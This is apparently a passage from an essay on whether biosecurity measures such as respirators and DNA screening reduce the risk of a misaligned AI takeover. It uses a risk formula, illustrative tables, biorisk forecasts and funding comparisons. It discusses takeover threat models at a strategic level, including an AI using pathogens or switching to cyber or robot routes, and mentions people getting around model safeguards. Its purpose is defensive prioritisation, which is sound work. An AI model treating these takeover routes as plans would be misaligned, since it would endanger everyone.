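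Human attackers can switch weapons, but often to something less deadly. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, spent around $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons. After its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Sarin doesn't pass from person to person, so it could never have killed millions. Closing the biological route to a group like this prevents most of the possible harm, even if the group always finds another weapon.

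An AI that took over by a different route would still cause the whole loss.

The best measures against people also differ from the best measures against an AI. At the time of his interview, most of Snyder-Beattie's budget went to prevention, such as screening DNA orders and stopping AI models from explaining how to make weapons. A model's refusal to help terrorists would not stop a misaligned AI that has the same knowledge. Screening might slow an AI that had to buy DNA, but not one that had the equipment to make its own.

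Mirror bacteria show how much prevention can achieve against human error. Snyder-Beattie used to put the chance that they would cause human extinction at 1 to 2 percent. He thinks it may now be 0.25 percent, because nearly all the scientists involved have turned against making them. These are loose guesses, and he also says the risk fell by a factor of two to four, which fits 0.25 percent only if he starts from 1 percent. Still, if he is even roughly right, some scientists did a great deal of good with few resources by persuading their colleagues, although a misaligned AI would have no reason to honor their agreement.

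### A formula for the effect on takeover

A rough estimate of how much biosecurity reduces the risk of takeover needs four numbers:

reduction in takeover risk = *R* × *b* × *e* × (1 − *s*)

*R* is the chance of an AI takeover without the new defenses, and *b* is the share of takeovers that would use the biological route. The defenses would block a share *e* of those takeovers, and a share *s* of the blocked AIs would switch to another route and succeed anyway.

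Suppose the total risk of an AI takeover, *R*, is 10 percent, and the biological route's share of that risk, *b*, is 30 percent. The chance of a takeover by the biological route is then 3 percent. Defenses that block half of those takeovers remove 1.5 percentage points. If no blocked AI succeeds by another route, the total risk falls from 10 percent to 8.5 percent. If 80 percent of blocked AIs succeed by another route, that adds back 1.2 points, and the total risk falls only to 9.7 percent. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

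It is easy to set *b* too high. It should include only takeovers that depend on a pathogen. That excludes the takeover in AI 2027, where the AIs release a pathogen after they have already won control.

The value of *s* depends on what else defenders have done. In the earlier worked example, closing only the biological route cut the AI's chance of takeover from 60 percent to 55, so *s* was about 92 percent. Closing the cyber route as well lowered *s* to 67 percent, or to zero if the AI valued cooperation enough. With the other inputs unchanged, takeover risk would fall by about 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points in these three cases. Biodefense therefore looks far better when combined with cybersecurity, although cybersecurity would then deserve some of the credit.

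The formula leaves out AIs that would have tried a pathogen and failed. If the defenses push such an AI toward a plan more likely to succeed, the formula overestimates their benefit.

### Comparison with other biological risks

Snyder-Beattie estimates a 1 to 3 percent chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival, apparently within the lifetimes of people alive today. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said the team believes its plan could at least halve the worst biological risks. Halving that risk would lower it by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for takeover risk in the illustrative case with 80 percent switching. The table varies the inputs to that case.

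| Change to the illustrative case | Reduction in takeover risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No change (*R* = 10%, *b* = 30%, *e* = 50%, *s* = 80%) | 0.3 |
| No blocked AI succeeds by another route | 1.5 |
| 50% of blocked AIs succeed by another route | 0.75 |
| 95% of blocked AIs succeed by another route | 0.08 |
| Takeover risk is 30% | 0.9 |
| Takeover risk is 1% | 0.03 |
| 60% of takeovers would use the biological route | 0.6 |
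| Defenses block 90% of biological takeovers | 0.54 |
| Takeover risk is 30%, and 50% of blocked AIs succeed by another route | 2.25 |

On their own, even perfect filters would raise the benefit only to 0.6 points. The share of blocked AIs that succeed by another route matters more. If that share were below two-thirds, the takeover benefit would exceed the bottom of Snyder-Beattie's range. With the other inputs unchanged, the benefit would match the top of the range only if the share were zero. With perfect filters, it would match the top if the share were half.

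Someone who thinks takeover is quite likely and switching is hard could reasonably conclude that takeover is the main reason to buy respirators. But people who expect a very high risk of takeover often expect a very capable AI, which would be good at switching, so high values of *R* and low values of *s* may rarely occur together.

The takeover benefit shouldn't simply be added to Snyder-Beattie's 0.5 to 1.5 points, because his estimate may already include some AI attackers. One of his examples of how biology could threaten human survival was an AI that attacks humanity with biological weapons. If he meant a 2 percent risk, with a quarter of it due to misaligned AI, halving the rest would save 0.75 points, and adding the takeover benefit of 0.3 would bring the total to 1.05. Halving the full 2 percent and then adding 0.3 would give 1.3 points, because some of the same attacks would be counted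 twice.

The totals also mix different outcomes. Snyder-Beattie's estimate is about human survival, whereas a takeover could leave everyone alive.

Other forecasters may be less worried about biology than he is. A 2022 forecasting tournament had 169 participants, including 89 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts considered biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. If the true risk of extinction from biology without AI attackers were 0.2 percent, halving it would save only 0.1 percentage points, less than even a takeover benefit of 0.3 points.

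### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

The evidence on smaller biological disasters is better. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, summarizes the main results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

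The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had done this by April 2025, though most participants hadn't expected it before 2030.

The experts also considered a future in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. They put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 1.25 percent, or 0.4 percent if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. If these annual risks stayed constant for 25 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 27 percent without the safeguards and about 10 percent with them. On these forecasts, the safeguards would be very valuable even if no AI ever tried to take over.

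A later experiment gave some reason to doubt that AI had helped beginners much so far. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks used in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict them. The median guess was that 27 percent of the novices with AI would complete all three tasks, and the virologists' median guess was 40 percent. Only 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

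The forecasters then lowered their median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. So experts had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Newer models might help more, and the trial provides little evidence about attackers who are already trained.

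Being able to look up information may also matter less than having it put together. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the nonprofit SecureBio says it makes a stark difference whether a person can ask a question and get all the information in one place.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgments to estimate the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It puts that chance at 0.15 percent a year, rising to 1.0 percent if AI helped many more science graduates make a virus like influenza and plan an attack. The increase equals 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The harm is roughly $100 billion a year. Preventing a tenth of it would be worth $10 billion a year, about three times the one-time cost of a $10 respirator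 for every American.

None of these figures measure the risk of takeover, which the survey's safeguards would do little to reduce. Those safeguards may also protect people for less time than the forecasts suggest, because they assumed that the law required developers to keep control of the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues report that models anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with biological and chemical abilities. When models' refusals stop working, DNA screening and physical barriers will have to provide more of the protection.

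### Why the two risks may peak in different worlds

The priority of biosecurity also depends on how fast AI improves. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a LessWrong essay, argues that AI raises biological risk by speeding up science in general. It claims that nobody currently knows enough to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that if AI packed a century of progress into a decade, someone might know enough by 2036, even if every AI refused to help with weapons. It adds that an AI could eliminate the danger only if it controlled all dangerous research, which would require it to control almost everything.

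The essay concludes that AI-driven biological risk is lowest in the worlds where takeover risk is highest. If AI goes quickly from speeding up biology to controlling the world, human attackers have little time to use the new knowledge, but researchers also have little time to make the AI safe. If the change is slow, both groups have longer to work.

One commenter objected that the argument assumes AI will speed up biology but not the work of managing its dangers, and pointed out that software companies can fix the flaws an AI finds before most attackers can use that AI. Another thought some governments may have been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades but have had no reason to. The second commenter also noted that the internet has made biological attacks easier, perhaps quadrupling the risk, yet few people would say the world should have shut it down in 1995. A third suggested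 directing AI toward detecting threats and away from riskier research.

These objections weaken the claim that faster AI must make biology more dangerous, but it still seems plausible that the two risks have opposite timing. An invented example shows why this timing matters. In both a fast world and a slower one, 30 percent of takeovers would use the biological route, but defenders in the fast world don't have time to finish installing their filters.

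| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk | 5% | 30% |
| Risk of extinction from human-made pathogens | 3% | 0.5% |
| Share of biological attacks that defenses stop | 50% | 20% |
| Share of blocked AIs that succeed by another route | 50% | 90% |
| Reduction in takeover risk | 0.38 points | 0.18 points |
| Reduction in extinction risk from human-made pathogens | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |

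If the two worlds are equally likely, nearly nine-tenths of biosecurity's benefit comes from the slow world. Investing in biosecurity is therefore partly a bet that AI progress will leave time to build defenses. Alignment research could reduce risk more in the fast world, where takeover is six times as likely, though it would also have less time to succeed.

The formula can also give the wrong answer if you average each input across the two worlds before multiplying. In this example, that gives a 0.55-point reduction in takeover risk. The true average is 0.28 points, about half as much, because takeover is more likely in the world where closing the route works less well.

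### Where the next dollar or researcher would do most

Snyder-Beattie chose biosecurity over AI because he considers it tractable and extremely neglected. He thinks fewer than 100 people work full-time on strategies that cover the worst biological scenarios, and he doesn't believe AI is more than ten times as important as biology. His estimate of the extinction risk from biology is 1 to 3 percent. If the risk from AI were 30 percent, the figure he uses for comparison, AI would be ten times as important at the top of that range and 30 times as important at the bottom.

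Biosecurity work could still reduce as much risk per person, because fewer people do it. Suppose 100 people can halve a 2 percent risk. On average, each reduces it by a hundredth of a percentage point. If 1,000 people worked on AI safety, they would have to cut a 30 percent risk by a third to match that average. But this comparison makes biosecurity look better than it should, because it uses the average rather than what the next person would add, and it leaves out the large amount of equipment the biosecurity plan needs.

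For reducing takeover risk alone, alignment looks like the better investment. In the illustrative case with 80 percent switching, biosecurity cuts takeover risk from 10 percent to 9.7 percent. An alignment project would match that by making takeover 3 percent less likely. With no switching, it would have to make takeover 15 percent less likely. Equipping one large country with respirators could cost billions of dollars. It seems easier to believe that billions spent on alignment and on testing AIs would reduce takeover risk by 3 percent, though there is no reliable way to check, and money can't quickly produce experienced researchers.

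The next table gives rough judgments about the main alternatives.

| Field | What more money or staff could buy | Who can do the work | What happens if the AI switches routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense with physical barriers | Respirator stockpiles, tests of cheap air filters | Engineers, manufacturers, government buyers | Most of the takeover benefit may disappear, but the protection against pandemics remains |
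| Cybersecurity for critical systems | Repairs to old software, protection for laboratories and AI companies | Security engineers | Some benefit remains, because many routes need hacking |
| Alignment research | Better training, and tests that reveal an AI's real goals | Machine-learning researchers, some with access to leading models | The benefit remains, because an aligned AI doesn't want any of the routes |
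| AI governance | Limits on dangerous systems, divided control of robots and weapons | Lawyers, officials, technical advisers | The benefit mostly remains if the rules restrict the AI itself |

Some parts of biosecurity are more neglected than others. In 2021, a congressional investigation found that the US government had spent nearly half of its medical stockpile budget over the previous decade on a single anthrax vaccine. More spending on that vaccine would have done little against an unknown pathogen. A donor could do more with equipment that hardly anyone buys. Snyder-Beattie says about $50 million, or about $9 per person, would protect the whole of Norway.

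Cybersecurity differs because most companies already have a reason to pay for it. A bank that loses money to hackers will hire its own engineers. Public or charitable money probably does more good protecting systems whose owners can't pay or don't bear all the harm from a failure, such as those of a small laboratory with dangerous samples.

Governance can cost less than equipment, since a legislature can pass a screening law without building anything. Its main drawbacks are the political effort it takes and the risk of a badly designed rule. Some governance work would also make biosecurity more valuable. If governments divided control of military robots, an AI that could no longer use bioweapons would find it harder to switch to a robot coup, and *s* would fall.

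Biosecurity and alignment often compete less for staff than for money. Snyder-Beattie wanted to carry out his plan in about two and a half years, and he was looking for people to make grants and run the manufacture and distribution of respirators. Few of them would otherwise have been alignment researchers. But a talented generalist who could work in either field does have to choose, as does a donor with a single fund for preventing catastrophes.

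### What official bodies and funders favor

Official research priorities now include protecting society as well as improving AI models. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues made "societal resilience" a fourth main area of AI safety research, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems and control. They argued that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They wrote the document as a research agenda to accompany the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence.

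Their biological priorities are mostly about human attackers. They want better measurements of how much AI helps someone make a weapon, training data without dangerous material, and worldwide screening of DNA orders. For loss of control, they recommend different work, such as tests that remain reliable when an AI knows it is being tested. This suggests they value biosecurity mainly as protection against misuse. They ranked research problems without assigning money to them, so the ranking doesn't show how a government should split its budget.

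Google DeepMind similarly treats misuse by people and misalignment as separate problems in its April 2025 technical safety plan. To address misalignment, it proposes training models to have acceptable goals, and monitoring them and limiting their access in case the training fails.

By the time of Snyder-Beattie's interview, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on biosecurity and was looking to spend hundreds of millions more. He thought the four-part plan, which includes respirators and clean air, could eventually use much more money than it was receiving, perhaps with help from other donors.

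The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced an initial $25 billion commitment in October 2025 to health and curing diseases, and to technical work on AI resilience. The total gives little indication of how much will go to biosecurity. If even 1 percent went to physical barriers, that $250 million would be enough to equip five countries the size of Norway, by Snyder-Beattie's estimate.

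### Should AI safety budgets pay for biosecurity?

People who expect the first dangerous AIs to be roughly human-level have good reason to put biosecurity near the top of their priorities. Such an AI might be in a hurry and have few workable alternatives, which would make *s* low. Barriers would also work even if alignment failed, and they are much easier to test than an AI's goals. If takeover risk is 30 percent and half of blocked AIs fail to find another route, the benefit is 2.25 points, more than the top of Snyder-Beattie's range for the whole plan.

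That argument also depends on *b* being fairly large. If people are more likely to hand power to AIs voluntarily, as Greenblatt suspects, pathogens may play a part in only a small fraction of takeovers. If *b* is 5 percent instead of 30, the 2.25 points shrink to less than 0.4.

Someone who sees biosecurity as a distraction can point out that in the illustrative case, 9.7 of the 10 points of takeover risk remain after an expensive program. A donor who spent $100 million meant for AI safety on respirators would do nothing about the AI's goals or the reasons people might trust it. Governments may also prefer respirators to alignment because a warehouse of equipment is easier to show voters. A minister could then claim to have dealt with AI risk while AI companies carried on as before.

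This objection applies strongly to moving money from alignment to biosecurity, but only weakly to funding biosecurity from other budgets. A health ministry that buys respirators instead of more vaccine for a listed threat takes no money from alignment research. Most of the benefits go to people who might otherwise die in a pandemic, so it makes sense for health and defense budgets to cover most of the cost.

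Treating biosecurity as a complement also helps funders choose among biological projects. If two projects would save about as many people from pandemics and terrorists, the one that would also hinder an AI takeover should come first. That favors equipment that works against an unknown pathogen, doesn't depend on a computer network and can be in place before AIs become much more capable. A respirator stockpile fits this description, so it would also reduce takeover risk. Stopping chatbots from helping terrorists might save more lives over the next few years, but it would do almost nothing to reduce that risk.
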